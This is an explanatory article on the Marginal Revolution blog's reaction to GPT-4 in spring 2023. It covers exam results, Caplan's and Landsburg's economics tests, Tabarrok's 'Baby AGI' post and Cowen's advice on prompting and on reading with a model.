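# Marginal Revolution's reaction to the GPT-4 release in March 2023

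## The blog, the model and the first week of posts

Marginal Revolution is an economics blog that Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, both professors at George Mason University in Virginia, have written since August 2003. On Tuesday 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, an artificial intelligence (AI) model that answered questions and wrote text better than earlier models. Over the next ten weeks, Cowen and Tabarrok judged what GPT-4 could do, advised their readers on using it and argued about what it meant for history. Both were well-read and already liked AI, but neither builds it. Their posts are a day-by-day record of how they reacted to a big advance, and contain enough definite claims to check in hindsight.

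### The blog's habits

Cowen writes most of the blog, and his posts are short. In an anniversary episode of his podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2023), he put the output at four to five posts a day, which he schedules in advance. A typical post quotes a paragraph or two from someone else's article, with at most a line of comment. Most days there is also a numbered list called "assorted links", whose items may be only three or four words long.

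A link on these lists is weak evidence of what Cowen believes. Marginal Revolution was one of the first places to mention Bitcoin, and Cowen told the podcast that he posted the link because it sounded interesting, though he didn't understand Bitcoin even superficially. Links about AI are also weak evidence of his views. A list that Marginal Revolution (2023) ran on a Sunday in January linked to a piece about Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, immediately followed by Marcus's own critical reply.

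Cowen has two other habits that make the blog's tone hard to judge. He says his style is to "assume the reader knows everything and give them nothing", and denies that the brevity hides a secret code, as some readers suspect. He also deliberately mixes optimism and pessimism in one post, partly to annoy people who want a single mood. Tabarrok posts less often and at greater length, and says he reduces a problem to one explanation where Cowen would list five. Tabarrok also capitalises his titles and Cowen does not, which helps tell their posts apart.

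### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers feed it an enormous amount of text and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Marginal Revolution's *Teaching and Learning Economics with the AIs* (2023), a post about a paper by the two authors, gives the example of "the Star-Spangled", which both a person and a model would complete with "Banner". The text only shapes the parameters and is not kept in a database, so the finished model can respond to a question that nobody has asked before. It can also produce a false statement or an invented source in the same tone as a fact, an error known as a hallucination.

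A model trained only to predict words may give answers far from what the user wanted. OpenAI therefore adds a second stage of training, which uses people's judgments of the model's answers to steer it towards useful ones. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, let users type requests, called prompts, to such a model in a chat window and get replies. The free version ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained as a "test run" of the computing system it later used for GPT-4. OpenAI first offered GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers, with a cap on use, and to developers through a waiting list. The model had little information about events after September 2021.

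OpenAI made its case for the new model largely with scores on exams written for people. The company tested both models on recent public tests and commercial practice papers, and estimated what share of human candidates each score would beat. It did not train the models specifically for the exams. A minority of the questions had appeared in the training data, so the company also ran each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. The table gives a selection of results from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), with approximate percentiles in brackets. The LSAT and the GRE are American admission tests for law school and graduate school respectively. The AP exams, marked from 1 to 5, are for high-school students taking university-level courses.

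| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 without image input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (of 400) | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) | 298 (90th) |
| LSAT | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) | 161 (83rd) |
| GRE quantitative | 147 (25th) | 163 (80th) | 157 (62nd) |
| GRE writing (of 6) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
| AP Macroeconomics | 2 (33rd–48th) | 5 (84th–100th) | 5 (84th–100th) |
| AP Microeconomics | 4 (60th–82nd) | 5 (82nd–100th) | 4 (60th–82nd) |
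| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |

The gains are large in law, mathematics and macroeconomics, but there are none in the essay exams. The last column gives the scores of the text-only version, which subscribers had in March 2023 because OpenAI had not yet opened image input to the public. On microeconomics, that version scored no higher than GPT-3.5.

The bar exam figure became the most famous of these numbers, but it has not held up well. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later study of language models on the same exam, reports that a 2023 reanalysis by a researcher named Martinez put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of a more representative group of candidates, and below the median of people who had qualified as attorneys. On the written parts, it fell to the 15th percentile of the qualified group. Going from the 10th percentile to around the 68th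 is still a big improvement for one model generation, but these results suggest an average lawyer overall who is poor at legal writing.

OpenAI made modest claims about GPT-4 in everyday use. It wrote that in a casual conversation the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "can be subtle", and that it shows only once a task is complex enough, so someone who chatted with both for ten minutes could reasonably have been unimpressed. In OpenAI's blind comparison on 5,214 user prompts, human raters preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of them.

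*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a retrospective on the series, credits the GPT-4 release with setting a pattern for publishing scores, safety disclosures and admitted limitations together. But OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety, so people outside the company had to judge GPT-4 by its scores and by trying it.

On launch day Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, confirmed that the chatbot in its Bing search engine already ran on GPT-4, as many had assumed. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told users that if they had tried the new Bing in the previous five weeks, they had already used an early version, GeekWire reported that afternoon. This makes it harder to compare the blog before and after the release. The paper that Cowen and Tabarrok announced that same week discusses Bing Chat alongside ChatGPT, so they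 may well have formed part of their opinion of GPT-4 before it was announced.

### What the authors thought before the launch

The best evidence of Cowen's earlier view is a Bloomberg column from late January 2023, *AI is improving faster than most humans realize*, which shows he was already excited. GPT-2, from 2019, had not wowed him, GPT-3 had intrigued him a year later, and ChatGPT left him "very impressed". He expected GPT-4 within months and thought many people were "in for a shock". He sorted his acquaintances into those who had not heard of language models, those who complained about the current ones, and those with some inkling of a "startling future". He planned to teach his students that semester to write a paper with a language model.

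Cowen also said in the column that he was not an "AI sensationalist". He expected neither mass unemployment nor the destruction of the world, but he thought people and institutions that learned to use the tools would gain a lasting advantage. He recommended using models to write the boring parts of computer code and as tutors, which he considered good for ideas but unreliable for checking facts. He did not forecast the rate of improvement, but he said the normal economy is a bad guide to it, since cars get a little better each year whereas language models "can make leaps". His example was AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that became the best chess player ever built after about four hours of playing against itself, though he granted that language models could not match that pace.

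How well did GPT-4 fit the idea of leaps? Only in part. OpenAI had forecast one measure of the model's performance shortly after training began, using a smooth curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word), and c is the loss that would remain however much computation was used. OpenAI fitted the constants a, b and c to small models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code that it had kept out of the training data. A similar method worked for the success rate on a set of short programming problems. Yet OpenAI conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict, and GPT-4 improved enormously on the bar exam but not at all on GRE writing. So the abilities a columnist would notice improved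 in jumps even though the loss fell smoothly. Companies also release models many months apart, so users see even smooth progress as a series of steps.

Tabarrok was, if anything, more impressed by AI than Cowen. Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* quotes a 9 January post by their colleague Bryan Caplan, an economist who thought the excitement overdone. Caplan wrote that his inbox was full of emails from Cowen "touting its glories", and that Tabarrok had assured him existing AIs could beat most of their economics students. Caplan gave ChatGPT his midterm in labour economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. On that exam at least, Tabarrok had overestimated GPT-3.5. Cowen's column reports the D alongside the news that an unreleased model from another company, Anthropic, had passed a graduate exam in law and economics under blind grading.

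Cowen was already enthusiastic before GPT-4 came out and had been recommending its predecessor to everyone he knew. Any change of tone after March has to be measured against that earlier enthusiasm.

### The first week

GPT-4 came out during a banking crisis. Silicon Valley Bank, which lent to much of the technology industry, failed on Friday 10 March, and on Sunday evening the US government guaranteed all of its deposits. For an economics blog, this was the main story. Cowen's longest piece in the days around the launch, posted on Marginal Revolution that Monday, argues that neither more nor less bank regulation is sure to work, because depositors and lenders adapt to the rules. Other posts discussed big banks' reluctance to buy Silicon Valley Bank and, later in the week, whether bailouts cause hyperinflation (he thought not).

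AI also appeared that week, mostly in the lists. The blog's archive pages are undated, but each list is named for its weekday, which shows the order. Saturday's list included a long collection of uses for ChatGPT. Sunday's noted that the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein was "coming around on AI". Tuesday's, from the day of the launch, had links on running language models on home computers and on the debate about such models involving the linguist Noam Chomsky. That weekend Cowen also devoted a full post to an essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who argued from informal experiments that smarter entities tend to behave less coherently, which would make it less likely that a machine would single-mindedly pursue the wrong goal. Cowen called it "speculative but interesting".

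The next post is titled "GPT-4". It appears directly above Tuesday's list, so Cowen most likely published it within hours of OpenAI's announcement. The archived copy has nothing under the title, and anything Cowen put there cannot be recovered. An embedded video or picture could have left such a gap, and the list for Friday 17 March has lost its contents in the same way. Cowen may also have published only the title. He once published a post containing only the words "Sarah Palin" to see what the commenters would do with it. In either case, the blank post is not evidence of awe or indifference. By contrast, *AI #4*, one of the long weekly surveys of AI news by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, covers the same week in 33 sections and gives the banking crisis a single line in brackets.

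By Friday Cowen was posting about AI more often. Excluding lists, two of his roughly ten posts in the days before the launch were about AI, compared with four of about ten between that Friday and the following Monday. These numbers are small, and some of the four posts are slight. "First book written with GPT-4?" consists only of a tweet dated 15 March in which the investor Reid Hoffman announced a book he had written with the model, which means he had access to it before the public did. In another post, Cowen asked readers what he should ask a GPT version of Jonathan Swift in an interview. In a third, he quoted approvingly the psychologist Steven Pinker's attack on fears of AI wiping out humanity.

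Saturday's list on Marginal Revolution (2023) had two items on what the new models could do. The first quoted a tweet by the policy analyst Sam Hammond about Copilot, an assistant that Microsoft was building into its office software. Hammond called the demonstration "incredible" and said a boss would soon be able to ask Copilot who did the least work and find the dismissal letter already drafted. Because the words are Hammond's, they show what interested Cowen but are only weak evidence of what he himself expected.

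The second item, in Cowen's own words, is that GPT-4 was playing chess "at an OK level, though it was never taught that skill". The remark is striking beside his January column, because AlphaZero had learned chess by playing hundreds of millions of games, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to predict text. "Never taught" needs qualifying, because the public internet is full of recorded chess games and OpenAI trained the model on public internet data, so GPT-4 had very probably seen a great many of them. But it had no training programme aimed at winning.

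Tabarrok made the boldest prediction of the week in his post "Chat Law Goes Global", where he wrote that all white-collar work was "going to be transformed over the next year". This went much further than anything in Cowen's January column, and it set a deadline. The post reported that the accounting firm PwC would give 4,000 of its legal staff access to Harvey, an AI tool for contract analysis and similar work. (The post calls Harvey OpenAI's chatbot, but the Reuters story it quotes calls it a startup.) Tabarrok remembered that IBM had promised much the same with its Watson system and failed. He thought this time was different because lawyers work with text, programmers had already changed how they worked, and he used the models every day.

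Sunday's list linked to a preview of GPT-4's ability to read images, which OpenAI was still testing with a single partner. In OpenAI's technical report, the model explains why a photograph of a bulky old monitor plug attached to a smartphone is funny. GPT-4 could also pass a simulated bar exam and play tolerable chess. Together, these abilities suggested a larger claim than any single test score could support, and the blog made that claim before the end of March in a post titled "Baby AGI is Here".

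## What the blog said GPT-4 could do

In the spring of 2023 Marginal Revolution moved easily between the claims that GPT-4 passed exams, that it had general intelligence, and that it did good work in real jobs. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model could score well in many subjects by repeating textbook material and still fail at a problem no textbook covers. A model that reasoned well about most things might still be too unreliable to use in a hospital.

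### Caplan's exams

Bryan Caplan ran the best-known test of the exam claim. GPT-3.5 had earned a D on his labour economics midterm in January, and he wrote in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that he had expected a C-, his usual grade for students who repeat slogans without understanding them.

Caplan then bet on his scepticism against Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI. *AI Bet!* sets out the terms. By 30 January 2029, an AI of Barnett's choosing will sit Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each. If it gets an A or A- on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500, which Barnett paid in advance. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok if he thinks an exam or its marking is unfair. Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised, so AI probably would too.

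Two months later, a reader named Collin Gray gave GPT-4 the same midterm. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, by Caplan, reports that it scored 73, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Barnett, who is not an economist, gave GPT-4 the exam separately and marked it himself, trying to match Caplan's strictness. He gave it 66, also an A. GPT-4's answers differed between the two runs, so the last two columns below reflect different answers as well as different markers.

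| Question (maximum mark) | GPT-3.5, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and the demand for labour (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| What Paul Krugman argued about job losses (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing car mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| What Steven Landsburg argued about open borders (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and the choice to study (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
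| IQ and the return on a degree (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and comparative advantage (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Total (100) | 31 | 73 | 66 |

Better recall explains some of the gain. Two questions ask what a named economist argued, and Caplan gave GPT-4 full marks on both. A reader of Caplan's blog, Bet On It, replaced those two marks with GPT-4's average on the other true-or-false questions and got 63.5, still above Caplan's cutoff of 60 for an A. But the biggest jump was on the minimum wage question, which required reasoning. GPT-3.5 wrote that firms would want fewer low-paid workers if inflation eroded the minimum wage, which is backwards. GPT-4 correctly wrote that employment might rise, and lost marks mainly for confusing a shift in demand with a movement along the demand curve.

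Both models failed the question about what happens to mechanics' wages if the government starts licensing mechanics and the quality of their work does not improve. GPT-4 answered that wages need not rise, because customers won't pay more for the same work. Caplan's answer is that wages must rise, because licensing reduces the number of mechanics while demand stays the same.

Caplan knew he was marking GPT-4's answers, though the money he had at stake and his stated views both gave him reason to be harsh. He was more worried that GPT-4 had been trained on his January post, which included the model answers. Friends assured him it had not. To make sure, he gave GPT-4 the midterm for a new course, for which he had written no earlier exams. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, as Caplan reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* on 3 April 2023. Some Bet On It readers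 complained that the exam mostly tested whether the candidate could paraphrase Caplan. The complaint has some merit, but GPT-4 also lost marks for failing to reproduce his views. It lost five points on a question about universal basic income, partly for not adding that the purpose of an experiment would be to show believers that the policy is misguided.

Caplan had thought a C plausible for 2023 and a B three years later. On Twitter he wrote that enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that "GPT-4 is the wolf", a remark the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted with delight. He did not concede the bet, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Two months before GPT-4's release, Tabarrok had boasted that AI could beat most of his and Caplan's students. That was wrong when he said it, but GPT-4 made it true, at least for Caplan's students.

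### Landsburg's exam

Aaronson, in *On overexcitable children*, predicted that people would come round one at a time, each when a model succeeded at a task they had designed and cared about. But two days after Caplan's second result, Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, reported in The Big Questions' *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) that GPT-4 had scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his recent final exams. The older ChatGPT had scored zero, and his students' median is about 75%.

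One of the nine questions concerns free coffee. In a country where everyone is identical, 100 people queue each day for raspberries at a controlled price. The government starts giving coffee to the people in the queue. Each cup costs the government $1, but the people value it at only 75 cents. What is the social cost? GPT-4 subtracted the value of the coffee ($75) from its cost ($100) and answered $25.

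Landsburg's answer is $100. The price of the raspberries can't rise, so people compete for them by waiting. Let v be the value of a place in the queue and w the cost of the wait. If v were greater than w, more people would want to queue, and they would turn up earlier to get a place. Since everyone is identical, this continues until w = v and nobody gains by queueing. Free coffee raises the value of a place to v + $0.75, so the wait grows until it costs v + $0.75 too. Each person gets 75 cents' worth of coffee but loses another 75 cents' worth of time, so nobody is better off and the government has spent $100.

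The comments on *GPT-4 Fails Economics* contain some good objections. One reader thought the question meant that only people already in the queue get coffee, which would make GPT-4's answer of $25 look right. Another argued that the queue would grow past 100 people, so the coffee would cost more than $100. Landsburg preferred his own answer, because the supply of raspberries is fixed, but said he would give the reader's answer full credit. A third reader thought many economists with PhDs would miss the point about the queue. Landsburg had also left out assumptions when he rewrote two other questions for the model, and made an arithmetic mistake in one of his own answers. Even with generous re-marking, GPT-4 would score far below his students.

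In another, simpler question of his, apples come from a monopolist and pears from a competitive industry. Their prices are the same, and you like them equally. Which should you buy if you care about society's gain? GPT-4 chose the pear, because competition is efficient and monopoly is not. But the competitive price of a pear equals the cost of producing one more, whereas a monopolist charges more than the cost of producing one more apple. If the prices are equal, the apple must cost less to produce, so you should buy it.

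GPT-4 came top in Caplan's class but failed Landsburg's exam partly because the two economists marked differently. Caplan gave partial credit for sensible standard reasoning, while Landsburg gave none for anything students should have known before the course, including a correct calculation of a monopolist's profit. The bigger reason is the kind of question Landsburg asked. A year later, Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (2024) that the questions are not technically difficult, but the answer a student would get from the textbook is almost certainly wrong. GPT-4 was very good at textbook answers. Its result on Caplan's exam fits this explanation, since it did worst on the mechanics question, where a plausible story about customers distracts from the supply curve. Landsburg's students had spent a term learning to spot his traps,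 so their 75% is a demanding standard.

One of Landsburg's readers told GPT-4 to consider only this one purchase and to calculate the gain step by step. It then chose the apple twice in a row, with the right reasoning, so a lack of knowledge was not its main obstacle. Landsburg suspected that it had copied the answer from his post, but the reader replied that it had no web access and that the two instructions alone had produced the right answer. Similarly, Tabarrok found in 2024 that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus could answer a version of the fruit question correctly after several rounds of leading questions. He pointed out that such questioning isn't much use to someone who doesn't already know the answer.

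The fruit question went unsolved for a surprisingly long time. In August 2024, Landsburg (2024) wrote in *What Aspiring Economists Aren’t Being Taught* that the latest ChatGPT still could not solve it. Cowen later described OpenAI's o1, a model built to reason at length before it answers, as "a very good economist" and invited people to stump it. A writer at Econlib tried a question that a smaller model had got wrong, and readers reported that o1 got it right. Blair-Stanek and Tobin (2026), in *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, reported that in 2025 its successor o3 earned grades from A+ to B on law school finals, marked on the same curve as the students. Anyone who inferred from Landsburg's exam that language models would not learn this kind of reasoning was too pessimistic.

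### "Baby AGI is Here"

About nine days after GPT-4's launch, Tabarrok announced on Marginal Revolution that a baby version of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, though writers put the threshold in different places. His post quotes one paragraph from "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper by Microsoft researchers, and offers no argument beyond "They are correct."

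The paragraph is more cautious than the title of the post. The researchers wrote that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence" and shows "sparks" of AGI. They based this on the variety of its abilities, which included reasoning, creativity and deduction, expertise in subjects from literature to medicine and coding, and tasks such as playing games, using tools and explaining its own answers. They also conceded that a lot of work remained before any system could count as a complete AGI. With his three words, Tabarrok presumably endorsed that concession too, and "baby" suggests that he meant something general but immature. He did not say what GPT-4 still had to learn, or what result would have changed his mind.

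The post had a reasonable case behind it. AlphaZero, the chess program Cowen had admired in January, was superhuman at a few board games and useless for anything else. GPT-4 could attempt a bar exam, a poem and a computer program without separate training for each. Cowen and Tabarrok had announced a paper on teaching economics the week before, and in it they explained why training a model to predict the next word might produce something so broad. To predict words well, they argued, a model has to behave as if it understood how concepts fit together, for example, that a car can be fast and red but not fast and slow at the same time. They thought language models probably build internal models to help with prediction. If so, the same mechanism could work for many subjects.

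But variety is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems. These models learn from an enormous range of human writing, so they will sound knowledgeable about almost everything whether or not they can reason about anything new. Problems with an unfamiliar twist are a better test, and GPT-4 did terribly on Landsburg's, even though it had mastered the subject's vocabulary. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is also a reason to want confirmation from people with less at stake.

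Landsburg's exam doesn't prove Tabarrok wrong, though. Landsburg says he has tried the fruit question on plenty of smart lawyers, accountants, entrepreneurs and scientists, and that almost nobody outside his classes gets it right. If failing it ruled out general intelligence, most educated adults wouldn't qualify. GPT-4 could also do the reasoning when someone told it what to look at, so it lacked the judgment to notice that a familiar-looking question was unusual. A person with that weakness would still be generally intelligent in the ordinary sense, but a poor choice for unsupervised work. The researchers' phrase "form of general intelligence" therefore seems defensible for GPT-4, but "AGI" does not if it means the full range of human intellectual tasks.

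Cowen was warier of the term AGI. In a late April post on Marginal Revolution (2023) about how governments would allocate access to a very capable AI, he wrote that he was not sure the concept was "entirely well-defined". Instead he listed things such a system might do, including evaluating regulations better than human analysts, sometimes outguessing asset markets and writing better Supreme Court opinions. He called these "a big stretch beyond current models", though well short of a super-brain. His list is more useful than Tabarrok's title because people could test each item. The post also shows that six weeks after the launch, Cowen did not think GPT-4 could replace the best human judgment in law or economic policy.

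### Doctors, novels and call centres

Tabarrok began "GPT-4 Does the Medical Rounds" by noting that the model had passed the medical licensing exam and that critics wanted to know how it would perform in the real world. He answered by quoting Isaac Kohane, a paediatric endocrinologist who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School and had apparently been working with GPT-4 for about six months. Kohane was "stunned to say" that it was clinically better than many doctors he had observed.

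Kohane is well placed to judge, and he had spent six months with the model, far longer than almost anyone else, but this is still one man's impression. Tabarrok doesn't say which patients or decisions Kohane had in mind, how many doctors he meant by "many", or how often GPT-4 made a dangerous mistake. Tabarrok had taken the line from a review by the cardiologist Eric Topol of a forthcoming book by Kohane, Peter Lee and Carey Goldberg, and he admitted that the review contained little more information. He was amused by Topol's discovery that GPT-4 might coach doctors to be more empathetic.

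Cowen recommended the book, *The AI Revolution in Medicine*, a month later, "especially for the skeptics". He quoted its finding that GPT-4 answered more than 90 percent of a full set of medical licensing problems correctly, and added that it could explain things very well. The score is striking, but it is another exam result, and licensing questions present the relevant facts already selected, while a real patient may leave out the important symptom. Cowen noted that the authors had advance access to the model with no editorial controls, which helps the book's credibility. But the book was not fully independent of the Sparks paper, because Sébastien Bubeck contributed to the book and was the paper's lead author.

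The blog's best evidence that GPT-4 could do useful work came from research on the history of the novel. Ted Underwood, a literary scholar, studies how much time passes in a typical 250 words of fiction. In a 2018 study, he and his colleagues had human readers judge 1,000 passages and found that the average time had fallen from about a day in the 1700s to about an hour. Soon after GPT-4 came out, Underwood tested whether it could do the same task as the readers, and Tabarrok reported the result in a post called "Time Passages".

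Underwood asked GPT-4 to work in steps: summarise the passage, reason about how much time it described, take the midpoint if the answer was a range, convert this to minutes and rate its confidence. In the example Tabarrok gave, the narrator of *Jane Eyre* recalls a childhood memory and describes dreaming of an infant on seven successive nights. GPT-4 left out the memory, counted the week of dreams and multiplied 7 by 24 by 60 to get 10,080 minutes, with moderate confidence. Overall, its estimates were more accurate than those of earlier statistical methods, and they agreed with the human readers nearly as well as the readers agreed with one another.

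This is a much better test than Kohane's remark. A scholar actually needed the task done, and Underwood could compare the model with both human judgments and older software. His later *Can language models predict the next twist in a story?* cites research showing that GPT-4 remembers many books in enough detail to fill in missing names, so he used GPT-3.5, which memorises less, for a study of plot. Memory probably matters less for judging elapsed time, since the number of minutes is not printed in the novel. But *Jane Eyre* is very famous, and a good result on it may not carry over to an obscure novel.

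Marginal Revolution also posted the abstract of "Generative AI at Work", a study of 5,179 customer support agents by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. The agents' employer gave them an AI assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average. Novices gained the most, while experienced agents gained almost nothing. This was the most solid measurement of AI at work that the blog posted that spring, but the abstract does not name the model, so it can't count as evidence about GPT-4. The gain was also much smaller than the transformation of all white-collar work that Tabarrok had predicted would happen within a year.

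The blog offered few direct comparisons between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Cowen made one in passing in April, while arguing on Marginal Revolution (2023) with a researcher who feared that natural selection would favour dangerous AIs. He wrote that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and that "we already see this with people preferring GPT-4 to GPT 3.5". He gave no figures, although OpenAI's blind comparison would have supported him. Cowen and Tabarrok mostly relied on their own daily use, reports from people they trusted and tests that others had run. The clearest before-and-after result came from Caplan, who had set out to prove Tabarrok wrong.

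## Using GPT-4 for reading, research, writing and work

Cowen and Tabarrok also told readers how to use the new models, and readers could test this advice more easily than a claim about general intelligence. "How to Learn and Teach Economics with Large Language Models, Including GPT", which they announced in the week of the launch, contains much of it. An economics blogger at Sex, Drugs and Economics (2023) called the advice "fairly high level". The advice starts with a general account of what a language model is.

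### Neither a search engine nor an autocomplete

Cowen and Tabarrok thought many people mistook ChatGPT for a chatty front end to the internet. In the extract they posted on Marginal Revolution, they pointed out that ChatGPT could not search the internet, and that Bing Chat could but did not fundamentally work that way. They asked ChatGPT how Fred Flintstone was like Hamlet, a question nobody seemed to have answered online. It replied that both struggle with their sense of purpose, since Hamlet doubts his worth and his ability to avenge his father, while Fred worries about his place in society and about providing for his family. They thought this "not a bad answer for a silly question". As further evidence, they noted that a powerful home computer could run a model, though very slowly, but could not store the internet.

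Autocomplete guesses how a query will end from queries people have typed before, so it offers little help with a new sentence. A language model can finish a new sentence because it behaves as if it understood how words relate.

The Flintstone answer is good evidence that ChatGPT was not looking things up. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because worries about one's purpose would connect Hamlet to almost any fictional character. Whether or not a model understands, if it composes each answer afresh, the wording of the question can affect the quality of the answer. What it writes also may not come from any document, even when it names one.

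### Asking for an expert's answer

Cowen suggested on Marginal Revolution that the best way to improve a prompt is to ask for the answer in someone else's voice. He used inflation as his example. A model would probably answer the plain prompt "What are the causes of inflation?" with the textbook list of strong demand, rising costs, expectations and growth in the money supply.

The improved prompt adds "as it might be explained by Nobel Laureate Milton Friedman". A good answer would then start from the equation Friedman relied on:

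MV = PY

Here M is the amount of money, V is how often each dollar is spent in a year, P is the price level and Y is real output. If V is steady, inflation is roughly money growth minus output growth, so 10% more money and 3% more output would raise prices by about 7%. This answer is more specific than the list and gives a student a mechanism to test, but it is one-sided, since a student who asked only for Friedman would learn little about oil shocks.

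Cowen did not include either answer in his post, so readers had to take his word for the improvement. He explained that Friedman's name directs the model to "a more intelligent segment of the potential answer space", and he recommended using intelligent-sounding words throughout the prompt for the same reason. Readers who disagreed with Friedman could pick someone else from a list of six economists, including Cowen and Tabarrok, or ask the model who the experts were.

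He also said a friend asked GPT-4 about the Norwegian author Jon Fosse and got a wrong answer. The friend asked again, requesting an answer from a Fosse expert, and the response was very good. One retry is weak evidence that mentioning an expert helped. GPT-4 gave different answers to the same questions on Caplan's midterm, so the second answer might have been better anyway.

Later experiments suggest that the trick is bad for factual questions. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) compared six models playing various roles, such as mathematician or critic, with the same models given no role. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short description of the expert, and to 66.3% with a long one. Asked how likely two dice are to total at least 3, one model without a role correctly answered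 35/36, since only a pair of ones totals less than 3. When playing a mathematician, the same model wrongly counted nine such outcomes.

The roles did help with style and format. On open-ended tasks marked out of 10, expert roles raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science questions by 0.60, but lowered coding scores by 0.65. Models trained to reason at length did better at reasoning, coding and science with almost any role, whether or not it fitted the task. Hu and colleagues concluded that these gains came from the extra context rather than the expertise.

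Other results are more favourable to Cowen. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert roles often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a colour, frequently made even the largest models worse, but Friedman's name is relevant to inflation. None of these experiments exactly tests Cowen's prompt, which asks for the views of a real, widely published person. His advice about intelligent-sounding words looks weaker. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, told GPT-4 to act as a genius writer, a great writer or just a writer, and asked his Twitter followers to judge the results. He reported in *A guide to prompting AI (for what it is worth)*, on One Useful Thing, that the praise didn't seem to help.

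Asking GPT-4 to answer in an expert's voice is a reasonable way to get a point of view or a better-organised explanation, but a poor way to get a fact right, which was the problem in the Fosse story.

Cowen has mostly stopped naming experts in his prompts. In Perell's podcast interview *Tyler Cowen* (2025), he said that naming particular scholars still works but is "not mainly what I do". He shared ten of his prompts in ChatGPT Pro's promotional newsletter *An “infovore” shares his chats*, and he didn't ask for an expert's voice in any of them. In some he still used intelligent-sounding words, as when he requested a "sophisticated artistic analysis" of the market for David Burliuk's paintings. In 2023 he had wondered whether humanity would divide into people willing to add "silly bits" to their prompts and people too embarrassed to. In February 2026 he told EconTalk (2026) that prompting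 would matter less and less because good prompting would happen automatically, though he thought that learning to ask better questions would never end.

### Reading with a model beside the book

In May 2023 a reader named Matthew asked Cowen for tips on reading contemporary nonfiction with GPT-4. The reply, Marginal Revolution's *How to read using GPT-4*, recommends paying for the better version of the model and choosing a book that is full of facts and needs a lot of background, often a history book. When you meet a name, battle, doctrine or event you don't know, you ask GPT-4 about it and then go back to the book. Cowen later gave the example of a book on Indian history that mentioned the Morley reforms of 1909. He asked what they were, then whether they applied to all parts of India, and could have kept asking questions.

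Readers get lost among unfamiliar names. Someone reading about a foreign court may meet dozens of officials, forget half of them and not know why the rest are important. A sentence or two on each makes the following pages easier to read. The same "running annotations" help much less with a book about people the reader already knows.

Cowen compared the result to "reading in clusters", reading several books on one subject so that each supplies context for the others. If GPT-4 supplies that context, one book can replace several. He concluded that people should read fewer books and get more out of each.

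The method is most useful when the names are obscure, but models are least reliable on obscure subjects. It should work best for people who are unknown to the reader but well documented elsewhere, like the ministers of a famous king. Matthew had asked what to do when GPT-4's knowledge was "less than perfect", a real worry with recent books because the model had little information about anything after September 2021. Cowen's answer was to keep reading and keep asking. The economist Arnold Kling reports in *Reading with AI* that the approach works fine for older books but not for very recent ones, which the model won't have been trained on.

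One solution is to give the model the book. Thomas (2026), in *How To Use AI for the Ancient Art of Close Reading*, describes converting a book to plain text, giving the model a summary of each chapter, and telling it not to reveal what happens later. The reader asks questions along the way and saves a summary of the conversation for the next chapter. Two of her colleagues tried this, one with a book and one with a technical paper, and found no hallucinations, but two demonstrations by people who built the software are weak evidence. Cowen, by contrast, said in Marginal Revolution's *How to read a book using o1* (2024) that there was no need to upload anything, because the model was smarter than most of the books you could give it. That may be true of the Morley reforms, but even a clever model won't have been trained on a book published last month.

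Cowen has partly followed his own advice to read less. He told Perell that he bought two or three books before interviewing the historian Helen Castor about Richard II and Henry V, when he would once have bought 20 to 30. He calls AI "the new secondary literature". Yet according to the ChatGPT Pro newsletter, he still reads two to three books a day, which suggests that he spent the time he saved on other books.

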